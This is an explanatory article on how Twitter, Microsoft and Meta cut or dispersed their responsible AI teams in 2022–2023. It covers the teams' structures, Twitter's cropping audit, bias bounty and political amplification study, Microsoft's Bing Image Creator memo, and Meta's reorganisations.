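# The 2022–2023 cuts to responsible AI teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

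## What responsible AI teams were and how they worked

Between November 2022 and November 2023, Twitter, Microsoft and Meta each dissolved a team whose job was to find and reduce harms from the company's own AI. Twitter began mass layoffs on the evening of 3 November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company. All but one member of its machine learning ethics team (called META for its initials, and unrelated to the company Meta) lost their jobs, according to posts by former staff that Gizmodo (2022) collected. Microsoft laid off the last members of its ethics and society team on 6 March 2023, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer. In November 2023, Reuters relayed a report that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team and moving most of the members to the group that builds its generative AI, which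 produces text and images.

How much each company gave up depends on what its team had been able to do. Responsible AI teams in the technology industry mostly did testing, advising and persuading, and seldom had the power to stop anything.

Responsible AI is work inside a company to find and reduce harms from its AI, such as bias, loss of privacy or unsafe output. Even people who do this work use the term loosely. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Twelve of them defined responsible AI as preventing harm, discrimination or bias. Six spoke of benefiting customers or society, and three thought it might be a buzzword or a marketing ploy.

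### Ways to organise the work

A central team is a separate group that serves many product teams and does not report to any of them. Microsoft's ethics and society team was one, with roughly 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and others at its largest in 2020. A policy office, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, writes the company's AI rules and reviews cases. A former employee told Platformer that Microsoft had needed both because people would read the office's principles and say "I don't know how this applies", and the ethics and society team would show them.

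Embedding means placing responsible AI staff inside the product teams whose work they are meant to check. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends it and proposes an "ethics engineer" or "responsible AI champion" who works with the developers as they build the system.

Review authority is the formal power to delay, change or stop a launch, and in principle a company could give it to any of these people. Eight of the people Hadley and colleagues interviewed worked at organisations with a board that reviewed algorithms. Five of these boards could decide whether a project went ahead, and all five were in health care or finance. The only board at a technology organisation could not. Eight boards are too few to give a rate for any industry, but the split makes sense, since banks and hospitals already had regulators and were used to reviewing risk internally.

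A hypothetical launch shows how much the form matters. Suppose a job site plans to release a feature on 1 June that ranks applicants for recruiters. The model learned from past hiring decisions, and it marks down people with employment gaps, who are more often women.

The policy office has a rule that ranking systems must treat groups fairly. If the product manager sends the case in, the office can confirm that the rule covers it. But the rule doesn't specify which difference between groups an engineer should measure, or how large a difference is too large.

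The central team can write that test, find the problem, and run the same test on every other ranking product the company sells. Its members can be blunt because the product manager does not set their pay. But somebody has to tell them the feature exists, and they need the product team's data and some of its engineers' time. They can then make a recommendation, which the manager may decline.

An embedded specialist would have known about the feature from the first planning meeting. In January, when the change was still easy to make, she could have argued for leaving employment gaps out of the training data. By May she would have been in a worse position, because her boss had promised the feature for 1 June.

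A reviewer with authority can delay the launch until the difference shrinks. But a reviewer who sees only documents depends on someone else having run the test, and the company can take away the reviewer's power to stop a launch. When a company replaces its central team with embedded staff, they see products earlier but have less independence. If nobody has review authority, a worried employee has to argue with her own boss about the deadline.

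### Why companies built such teams

Most technology companies began active work on responsible AI in 2018, according to Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. That was the year of the "techlash", the public turn against large technology firms. It followed scandals over data and disinformation, and Congress called executives to testify (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*). Companies responded by publishing AI principles and hiring social scientists and engineers to work on fairness and transparency. Critics soon called much of this "ethics washing", meaning that companies were exaggerating their concern for ethics to protect their reputations.

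No law in the United States obliged a company to have a responsible AI team. Hadley and colleagues list the other motives for having one as reputation, money and the organisation's own mission. These motives leave the company free to judge how much of the work is enough, and to change its mind. Three of their interviewees worried that such roles looked vulnerable in a downturn. Another said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to be fired, because they scored badly on performance measures designed around code and efficiency. Success in this work means preventing harm, which is hard to show in an annual review. An earlier example came from Meta, which disbanded a different group, the Responsible Innovation team, in September 2022 as its share price and profits fell. That team had looked for ethical problems in Meta's products (Fortune, 2022).

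### What the work was like before the cuts

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, all in roles that directly involved products. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's four co-authors, later led Twitter's ethics team. Fourteen interviewees worked alone rather than in a team, and eleven did the work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. The researchers found interviewees through contacts and referrals, and 21 were in the United States, so these figures describe a network of practitioners better than the industry as a whole.

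Most of the obstacles these people faced arose because their companies acted only under outside pressure. Staff learned to use this, and some would ask in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", referring to the investigative news organisation. In several cases a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model headed for release. Interviewees also had to describe their results in clicks, new users or lost customers, none of which measures a harm avoided. It was often unclear who was responsible for the work. By October 2020 some interviewees had left their organisations.

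It helped to have internal review boards, a way to escalate problems to management, roles that worked across or within product groups, and accountability built into normal development. Rakova and colleagues class these arrangements as "emerging", meaning that fewer interviewees had them, and add that even where they existed, determined individuals still did most of the pushing for responsible AI. They then took the early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed what a typical AI company should change. Several groups wanted a veto over AI systems that no other consideration could override, available at many levels from individual employees to oversight committees and board members. Participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, so their answers are better evidence of what practitioners felt they lacked than of what would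 work.

Ali and colleagues looked more closely at why sympathetic companies produced so little change. They spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022 and interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without a responsible AI role and described how ethics work looked to them. The researchers approached more than 150 people, but many refused, often citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to say which way those refusals skew the results.

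Ali and colleagues base their explanation on "decoupling", a term from the sociology of organisations for a gap between formal policy, daily practice and results. A company may adopt a policy that nobody follows, or staff may follow it without changing the product much. At the invented job site, the second case would mean that staff file a fairness assessment on time but the ranking still marks women down. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this second problem because fairness is hard to measure and the company's main business has its own goals.

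Launch deadlines were the most direct cause. Product managers controlled the time and money and were responsible for meeting the launch date. One interviewee, called Sam in the study, recalled that teams were perfectly friendly but told her, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch". Teams also tended to ask for advice after they had trained the model, when any serious change meant a delay, and the ethics workers then looked like the cause. Another interviewee, Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

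Company metrics made responsible AI work harder to justify. Many companies set a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and judge staff by how much they add to it. James, an intern at a company that made its money from user engagement, had to show that leaving its platform alone would lose more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. People who wanted caution had to prove their case, and the company's data systems did little to support the analysis that might have done so. Engineers who received fairness tools asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often nobody could give them a principled answer.

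Reorganisations also did particular damage to these teams, because people without authority get things done through colleagues who know and trust them, and every reorganisation broke some of those relationships. James had three bosses in a three-month internship. In June 2022, Meta announced that its Responsible AI organisation would join a team called Social Impact, as part of a wider move of AI work from a central organisation into product groups (Meta, 2022).

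Siva, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He argued that small teams could not audit every product and that each product group had its own standards and launch reviews. He has a point about scale, since a few dozen people cannot check everything that a company of many thousands releases. His confidence in the product groups is less convincing, because academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A small minority of interviewees described a mandatory assessment at the start of development that sent sensitive uses to a committee for approval, and they mostly liked it. Elsewhere it was up to individuals to object, at some risk to their careers, and many of them brought up what had happened to Timnit Gebru.

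### The dispute at Google in December 2020

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. She was well known for a 2018 study showing that facial recognition systems misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35% of the time but were nearly always accurate for white men. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the ethics of large language models, the systems that now run chatbots, and Google asked her to withdraw it, as Fortune (2020) reported.

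She gave her side in an email to an internal list for women in Google's AI research group and their allies. Platformer printed it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. She wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had told public relations and policy staff about it before she began writing. Her manager's manager then called a meeting with a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within days. She could hear the criticisms only when her own manager read them to her from a confidential document, and she could not learn who had written them. On 2 December she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her over the email. She added that she had set conditions for staying and that her superiors had treated them as a resignation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

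Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that Google required two weeks to review a paper but had received this one a day before its deadline, and that the authors had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it left out recent work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review. Dean wrote, "We accept and respect her decision to resign."

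In both accounts, Gebru set conditions and Google refused them. The accounts differ on whether the review was ordinary, which outsiders cannot settle from two emails, and on whether she resigned. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, a Google manager told her in a third message that her employment should end sooner than she had proposed because of what she had sent to colleagues. Google therefore chose the date she left, even if it was entitled to read her conditions as a resignation.

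The dispute was over a paper and one researcher's job. Google kept its Ethical AI team, though several more of the group's leaders left afterward. The dispute made public how little protection such staff had. Google held the formal power of review and used it on the ethics team's own paper.

### What it means for such a team to last

A safety function is durable if it lasts when a company's priorities or owners change. Durability can refer to the team, as a named group with its own people and budget; the staff, who may stay at the company in other jobs; the authority to delay a launch; or the output, such as tests, tools, published studies and changes already made to products.

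A company can keep some of a team's jobs, identity, output and authority while losing the rest. Dispersal, which means dissolving a team by moving its members to other teams, saves jobs but ends the group. Meta did this with most of its responsible AI staff in 2023. Microsoft's team kept its name for five months after most of its members had left it. A toolkit that a team has published can remain available after the company lays off the people who made it. Authority is harder to count as a loss, because many of these teams never had any.

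Suppose the job site dissolves its central team and moves the woman who wrote the fairness test into the group that builds the ranking feature. She still has a job, and the test still runs every night and finds the same difference between men and women, but nobody at the company has to do anything about it.

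## Twitter: the ethics team's studies and its elimination in November 2022

Twitter's ethics team began among the company's researchers. Luca Belli, a mathematician, co-founded it and led its research, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute (*Luca Belli*). Around 2020 the team left what the technology organisation TechPoint called Twitter's "research silo" and started working alongside the product teams. Twitter appointed Rumman Chowdhury as the team's director in February 2021, The Next Web reported. She had run responsible AI at the consulting firm Accenture and then founded Parity, a start-up that helped companies audit their models. Twitter hired her team along with her.

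That April Twitter announced a company-wide programme called Responsible ML (for machine learning) and put the ethics team in charge of it. The team was to assess unintentional harms in Twitter's algorithms and help the company decide which to tackle first. Chowdhury told Tech Brew in *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021) that she wanted its members to be "trusted consultants". She had written a set of questions to sort models into high, medium and low risk, and her staff would then test a model with the people who ran it. She did not mention any review authority, but the team met regularly with some of Twitter's most senior executives, and she regarded that access as essential.

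In the April announcement, Twitter promised to study how it cropped photographs, whether its timeline recommendations treated racial groups fairly, and how it recommended political content in seven countries. The cropping study appeared in May 2021 and the political one in October.

### The cropping audit

From 2018, Twitter cropped photographs with a model that predicted saliency, or how strongly each part of a picture draws the eye. Its developers had trained it on recordings of where people looked. The software centred the crop on the point with the highest score. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, posted that the crop favoured his face over a Black colleague's, and over a weekend other users began running their own tests.

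A few striking examples could not show a pattern, and the largest test by a user had only 92 trials. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra ran a much larger test in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They sorted photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database, into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they placed a random photograph from each group side by side in one image and recorded which photograph contained the point the model scored highest. They did this 10,000 times per pairing. If the model treated two groups alike, each group would have the highest-scoring point in about half the draws, and with so many draws a share above 51% was unlikely to be due to chance.

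One result in the table comes from the paper. The other four are converted from figures in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), where Twitter gave them as distances from 50%.

| Groups compared | Share of draws won by the first group |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 58% |
| White and Black people | 54% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |
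| White women and Black men | 63.5% |

Yee and colleagues then scored each photograph separately and compared the scores. The preference for women remained, but the preference for white faces shrank among women and reversed among men, so the racial gap depended partly on what else was in the picture. The researchers suggested a possible cause: many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. They did not test whether the eye-tracking data contributed. It is also unclear what that data was. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, a later outside study, notes that Yee and colleagues' paper lists three public datasets, while a Twitter blog post mentions additional third-party data.

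Always choosing the top score made small differences matter more. If one face scores 0.51 and another 0.49, every viewer sees a crop centered on the first face.

Users had also complained that the software cropped to women's bodies, but the researchers found no such pattern. In samples of 100 men and 100 women, at most three crops per group missed the head, usually because of something like the number on a sports jersey. Yee and colleagues thought these crops could still do harm, since a person who sees a woman's body without her head doesn't know that a jersey number caused it. They advised Twitter to remove the saliency crop instead of adjusting it until it favored each group equally, because even with a perfectly balanced model, people could not choose how they appeared.

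Two of the audit's three authors, Yee and Tantipongpipat, belonged to the ethics team. The third, Mishra, came from a group that improved Twitter's models for the content of tweets.

Public complaints evidently started the product change, and how much the team contributed is less clear than later coverage implied. Gizmodo wrote that Twitter stopped using the algorithm after the team found evidence of racial bias, but Twitter had promised to rely less on the algorithm in October 2020, before Chowdhury arrived. The company began testing uncropped photographs in March 2021, launched them for everyone in early May, and published the audit on 19 May. The team then showed that the complaints about race were right on average, which gave the company a reason to stop using a model for cropping altogether.

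This is still a good example of an ethics team helping to change a product that some 200 million people used every day. The change was fairly easy to accept because it didn't affect the ranking system that determined which tweets people saw. The removal took time, and in September 2021 a Twitter spokeswoman still described it as "a work in progress", with photographs on the website yet to come.

### The public bias bounty

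Yee thought the audit was too narrow because it had reduced race to Black and white and left many other possible problems unexamined. Chowdhury responded by borrowing a practice from computer security, where companies pay outsiders who find flaws. From 30 July to 6 August 2021, anyone could examine the cropping model and its code for harms and submit an assessment for a cash prize. Twitter (2021) called the contest the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty.

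The team had about four weeks to organise it. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Chowdhury first won over Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, and then Jack Dorsey, the chief executive. Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, had to get the plan past the legal, information security and marketing teams, and found it helped to remind people that Agrawal supported it. The team had no formal power, so it could get unusual things done only while senior executives backed them.

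Scoring the entries was harder than in a security contest, where an attack either works or fails, because people disagree about what counts as harm and how serious it is. The team wrote a scoring guide and asked four judges, including Twitter's head of security, for comments. The guide gave extra points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged entrants from studying small groups, such as trans people, who may suffer the worst harms.

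Eight entries had arrived by the last evening and roughly 32 by the next morning. First prize went to Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. He showed that beauty filters could game the model, which favoured young, slim and lighter-skinned faces (HotHardware, *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*; Tech Brew, *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, 2021). Other winners found that the model rarely picked people in wheelchairs, preferred emojis with lighter skin, and favoured English text over Arabic in memes. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew.

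For that money Twitter learned about kinds of bias that its own audit had not covered, but it also got headlines calling its algorithm racist, ageist and ableist. The company could accept the headlines more easily because it had partly withdrawn the algorithm three months earlier, so no entry put a launch at risk. Twitter's rules described the contest as a one-off, but Chowdhury hoped to make it a permanent programme, which would have needed much more investment.

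### The study of political amplification

The political study examined the home timeline, which was more central to Twitter's business. When the company introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of accounts on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this control group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline.

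To measure amplification, the researchers took the share of users with ranked timelines who saw at least one tweet from a given set, divided it by the same share in the control group, subtracted 1, and expressed the result as a percentage. For example, if 3% of users with ranked timelines and 2% of the control group saw at least one of a party's tweets, the party's amplification was 50%.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, using tweets from April to August 2020. Ranking raised the reach of every major party. In Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, France and Spain, it raised the reach of the main right-wing party significantly more than that of the main left-wing party. In Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In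 the United Kingdom it rose 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Contrary to a common belief, parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

When the researchers looked at politicians individually, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each viewer once. For example, the tweets of two politicians from the same party might reach the same 100 people without ranking and 200 people each with it, so each politician has an amplification of 100%. If ranking shows their tweets to the same 200 people, the party's amplification is also 100%. If it shows them to two separate groups of 200, the party's audience grows from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300%.

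The results for news were weaker. Ranking amplified right-leaning American outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones, but the pattern varied depending on which organisation's media bias ratings the researchers used. They also warned that members of the control group saw tweets shared by people with ranked timelines, which they expected to make the measured effects too small.

None of this explained why the right did better. Williams and Chowdhury told Platformer in November 2021 (*How Twitter got research right*) that the cause might be how Twitter weighted its recommendations or how people behaved. Right-wing politicians might, for example, write tweets that attract more comments, which the ranking system then promotes. In that case it was not obvious that Twitter should do anything, and Chowdhury did not want the company to engage in "social engineering of people's voices". Twitter could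 respond to the cropping problem by removing the model and letting people choose the crop, but the team had no clear remedy for this effect, even though it had measured it well.

The study also relied heavily on people outside the ethics team. Twitter had been running the experiment since June 2016 and using it to improve the ranking. Belli was one of six authors; another, Moritz Hardt of the University of California, Berkeley, was a paid consultant. Outside researchers have since borrowed the idea of the measure. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), for example, used test accounts that its researchers set up. But outside researchers cannot reproduce Twitter's control group of real users, whom the company kept on an unranked timeline for years.

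### The layoffs of November 2022

The same Platformer article praised Twitter for publishing such findings and warned that "teams like this are fragile", because a budget cut or a reorganisation could end them. In April 2022 Elon Musk signed a deal to buy the company. Turmoil in another of Twitter's research groups came to a head that month, according to an article excerpted by the Social Science Research Council. Chowdhury later said the ethics team was "rightfully worried about what this leadership change would entail", as quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

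On Thursday 3 November, a week after Musk completed the purchase, Twitter emailed its roughly 7,500 employees to say that layoffs were coming and that they should stay at home the next day. Chowdhury was locked out of her work email that evening and posted, "Has it already started? Happy layoff eve!" Her colleague Kristian Lum reported that only one member of the team had kept a job. VentureBeat later reported that the whole team had been cut, but Lum's count is more precise and came from an insider. Fortune (2023) placed the cut days before the mass layoffs, which is hard to reconcile with the posts that Gizmodo collected at the time. Fortune also reported that former employees had described the team as working on "important new research on political bias".

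Twitter cut about half of its staff, according to reports at the time. Musk had earlier considered cutting 75%. He also wanted to save up to $1 billion a year on infrastructure. The company's email said the layoffs were needed to put Twitter "on a healthy path".

### Cost-cutting or a choice to drop scrutiny

Twitter's new owner was cutting half of the company, so the ethics team was likely to lose some people. Cost-cutting explains the date and speed of the layoffs and the thousands of other job losses, but not why this team lost nearly everyone. If each member of a ten-person team had independently faced a 50% chance of being laid off, the chance of losing nine or more would have been about 1%. Layoffs aren't random, however. Companies decide which kinds of work they can do without, and Twitter also dismissed its entire human rights team.

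Critics thought the choice reflected Musk's views. Triveni Gandhi, who led responsible AI at the software company Dataiku, told VentureBeat that "of course they are the first to be laid off", given what Twitter's new leadership had indicated about ethics and trust. Kirsten Martin, a technology ethicist at Notre Dame, told TechPoint that the firings were unsurprising because Musk had bought Twitter to end its content moderation policies. But the ethics team's published work was about cropping and ranking, not moderation. Martin's explanation is more plausible if Musk's side failed to make that distinction, which is roughly what Chowdhury believed. She complained that people took ethics work for part of a "woke liberal agenda" when it was scientific. The Berkman Klein Center's *I Watched Elon Musk Kill Twitter's Culture From the Inside* introduces her essay for The Atlantic, in which she wrote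 of the harm that "unchecked power in tech" can do.

Chowdhury witnessed the takeover but had just lost her job because of it, so her account is better evidence of how the team understood its treatment than of what Musk intended. When Gizmodo asked whether work on AI accountability would continue, Twitter did not immediately respond. An owner who wanted to keep only the people who built, ran and sold the product could have dismissed the same team without wishing to escape scrutiny. Most likely, the need for savings determined the size of the cut, and the team was included because somebody judged that Twitter could do without its work. Whether hostility influenced that judgement is uncertain.

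When Musk announced his plan to buy Twitter, he seemed to favour more openness about how the platform worked, as researchers at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics pointed out after the layoffs. Yet he dismissed the people who, in the words of Joan Deitchman, one of the team's managers, had been "pushing for algorithmic transparency and algorithmic choice". Dismissing them is consistent with favouring transparency if transparency means publishing the code, as the company later did with part of its ranking system. But even with access to Twitter's code and data, the team could not explain why the right got more amplification. It could measure the difference only because Twitter had kept a control group and had people who knew how to use it.

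Four months later, on 16 March 2023, Musk shared the news of Microsoft's layoffs and asked, "Microsoft fired their AI safety team?" (Entrepreneur, 2023). He apparently thought that a company investing heavily in AI should have such a team, and did not see the team he had dismissed as the same kind.

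## Microsoft and Meta: two teams reduced and then dissolved in 2023

Musk's question concerned Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about seven people left when the company closed it. Microsoft kept other staff who worked on responsible AI, and it had no new owner, so a takeover cannot explain the decision. The evidence of the reasons is also better than at Twitter, because Platformer obtained a recording of an executive explaining to the team why he was breaking it up.

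### The team's work and the October 2022 reorganisation

The ethics and society team showed designers how to apply Microsoft's AI principles and wrote rules where none existed, a former employee told Platformer. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harms a product might cause and discuss them during development, and published it as part of a "responsible innovation toolkit". By 2022 the team was looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into products across the company.

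In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of the team's members to other jobs. At a meeting with the team, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president of AI, attributed the move to pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive. He said the pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed" was "very very high".

One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society and that these were significant. He said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same". But he denied that the team was going away. He said it was "evolving", and that the "central hub" would hand over its responsibilities to product teams, which would do more of the work themselves.

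Montgomery's recorded remarks to his own staff are better evidence of motive than a press statement, and nothing comparable has come out about Twitter or Meta. The money at stake also makes his account easy to believe. Microsoft had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, and when it relaunched its search engine Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. But Montgomery was explaining the October transfers, not why Microsoft later closed what was left of the team.

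The remaining members said the team struggled to carry out its plans with so few people. On 6 March 2023 they joined a video call for a "business critical update" from Montgomery and learned that the team was ending after all. Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time and may have closed the team simply to save money. The October transfers had already made the team easier to close, since it could do less and only a few people would lose their jobs.

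### The Bing Image Creator memo

Bing Image Creator uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to turn written descriptions into pictures. Microsoft's researchers tested it in 2022 and found that a prompt with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could copy a working artist's style in seconds, which threatened the artist's income. The ethics and society team wrote a memo on the risks to Microsoft's brand.

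The team was also worried about ownership and consent. OpenAI had changed its terms to give users full ownership of the images they made. The team thought it "ethically suspect" to tell people they owned an image if the software had replicated somebody else's work. It also thought that few artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data and that many did not know about it.

The memo made its case on business grounds, arguing that complaints from artists could bring bad publicity and that Microsoft should deal with the problem before it damaged the brand.

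They proposed several remedies, two of which Platformer described: blocking users from entering the names of living artists, and building a marketplace that would show an artist's work for sale when someone searched for their name. Employees said that Microsoft adopted neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022, the month of the reorganisation. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff.

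Both statements could be true, since Microsoft may have chosen another remedy from the list or come up with its own. But Platformer's article gives no details of the modification, so readers can't judge whether it helped artists. The marketplace would have been a new line of business, so a company in a hurry would understandably leave it out. Blocking names looks much easier and would have stopped the prompts the researchers had tested, although users could still have described a style without naming anyone.

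The team found a serious problem before the launch, explained it clearly and suggested what to do. Other people decided how much of the advice to take, and the employees' account does not suggest that the team could delay the launch until its concerns were resolved.

### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft maintained throughout that it was doing more of this work. Its spokesman Frank Shaw told The Washington Post, in an article that Prasashan republished, that fewer than ten people had lost their jobs and that some former members had joined other groups working on responsible AI. He added that hundreds of people across the company worked on these issues.

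Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave a fuller defence on 1 May in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that in 2022 the company had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to models such as GPT-4, and had moved members of the ethics and society team into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. She wrote that nearly 350 people now worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the others as a core part of a different job.

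These figures are good evidence that Microsoft had not given up on responsible AI. Even the full-time staff outnumbered the ethics and society team at its largest by more than four to one. The figures are weaker evidence against the employees' complaint that a particular skill had been lost. One of them told Platformer that the closure left a gap in the "holistic design" of AI products, and a larger policy staff would not necessarily fill it. Crampton noted growth since 2017 but gave no earlier total, and did not say how many of the 350 worked in product teams or could delay a launch. About 220 of them had other duties, which probably came first when a deadline was close.

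Crampton attributed the closure to Microsoft's experience of which structures worked best, and did not mention the pressure for speed that Montgomery had described. Both explanations could be true, because a company can believe that embedding works better and also want to release its products sooner. But Montgomery's account should carry more weight, at least for the October transfers that removed most of the team, because he gave it at the time to the people affected. Crampton was writing after the closure had, in her words, drawn "considerable attention".

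### Meta's reorganisations

Meta dissolved two teams with similar names, fourteen months apart. The first, Responsible Innovation, worked on the ethics of Meta's products in general. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, set it up in 2018, and it had about two dozen members, including engineers and ethics experts, according to *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022). The team consulted users, academics and outside privacy specialists about new products and updates. Its leader, Zvika Krieger, had already left when Meta disbanded it in September 2022, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'* (2022).

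Meta planned to reassign most of the members but did not guarantee everyone a job. Its spokesman Eric Porterfield denied that the company was retreating. The work was "more of a priority than ever, not less", he said in CNET's *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*. He said that Meta had more people doing this work inside product teams than two years before, and that the "overwhelming majority" of former members were continuing with it elsewhere in the company, but he gave no numbers. Two months earlier, Meta had reported its first fall in revenue as a public company, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that teams would shrink. Meta therefore had a financial reason to break up the group, whatever it believed about embedding the work in product teams.

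Meta had already reorganised the Responsible AI team in June 2022, when it broke up its central AI organisation. Meta (2022) said that the central structure had made it hard to integrate AI deeply into products. It gave the product groups ownership of their AI systems on the condition that they also kept advancing the state of the art, but set no similar condition about fairness or safety. Responsible AI moved to Social Impact, while teams that worked on recommendations and advertising joined product engineering. Meta did not explain in the announcement why it placed Responsible AI there. Jerome Pesenti, who had run the central organisation and planned its break-up, left the same month.

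Insider reported in October 2023, according to Benzinga's summary in *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, that the Responsible AI team started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40 and then fell to an estimated 25, with staff cuts after its move to Social Impact. Benzinga wrote the summary partly with AI tools, so the figures are best taken as approximate.

Meta had set up the team to make sure the company used AI ethically, but the team's purpose increasingly became legal compliance. One insider said the new question was how to "make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Pesenti told Insider that the shift had begun in 2022 under Esteban Arcaute, the team's technical engineering lead. He thought it was reasonable but acknowledged that not everyone welcomed it.

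Pesenti's view has some merit. A product manager can ignore an ethical objection more easily than a warning that the company will be sued, so compliance work may have given the team more influence over the questions it still asked. But a team limited to compliance stops asking other questions. Microsoft's memo is a good example, because the law on AI-generated images was unsettled when the team wrote it. Getty Images, a photo agency, did not sue the maker of another image generator until February 2023. A team that looked only for clear breaches of the law could have tested Bing Image Creator and reported no problems.

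Meta's team published more than 20 "system cards", which explain to the public how the recommendation systems on Facebook and Instagram work, though some insiders thought the cards had taken too long. Meta's *Responsible AI* page also describes a machine learning method that Meta developed to distribute advertisements for jobs, credit and housing more evenly. People's interests and the competition between advertisers can affect who sees an advertisement, even if the advertiser doesn't target any group. The page presents this as the company's work, and it is unclear how much of it the team did.

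### The summit submission and the dispersal

In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit. It published the answers on 27 October in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Meta (2023) answered that "we continue to invest in our Responsible AI Team", which supported work on privacy, fairness, accountability and transparency.

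On 14 November Rob Sherman, a vice president of policy at Meta, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that racial bias and fairness were "another big area of investment for us" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Four days later Meta confirmed that it was splitting up the team.

Most members of Meta's Responsible AI team would go to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to a Reuters story in The Financial Express, *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023). A spokesperson said Meta wanted to bring them closer to the development of its core products and that they would still support responsible AI work across the company. The move was part of a plan to put more resources into generative AI, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023).

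The submission was not necessarily untrue, since the team still existed on 27 October and whoever drafted the sentence may not have known that it would be broken up. But if Insider's figures are roughly right, the team had already lost about a third of its people, so "continue to invest" gave the wrong impression even then. Twenty-two days after the government published the submission, Meta confirmed that it was breaking up the team. Sherman's evidence holds up better because he spoke about a kind of work rather than the team that did it.

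Other parts of the submission did not depend on the team continuing to exist. For example, Meta described how employees and outsiders had tested its language model Llama 2 before release by trying to make it produce harmful output. Meta had also added two system cards for its new generative AI features to the 22 it already had.

The team had published system cards about the recommendation systems on Facebook and Instagram, which billions of people were already using. In its statement, Meta named only generative AI and infrastructure as areas the team's members would move to. They may therefore have worked more on new products and less on existing ones, unless the promised support across the company turned out to be substantial.

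### The argument over embedding

Microsoft's team had lost about three-quarters of its people before the company closed it, and Meta's had lost about a third. Both companies said the remaining staff would be more useful inside the product teams, the same reason Meta had given for disbanding Responsible Innovation. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University told TechTarget that Meta might be redistributing its experts for strategic reasons, or might have wanted the team to contribute more to revenue.

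Crampton made the best case for embedding. She wrote that Microsoft copied the model it had already learned to use for managing privacy, security and accessibility across a large company. Each main business group had a senior leader in charge of responsible AI, and a network of "champions" worked with colleagues day to day. She argued that a single team could not have done the job, and at a company of Microsoft's size she is surely right.

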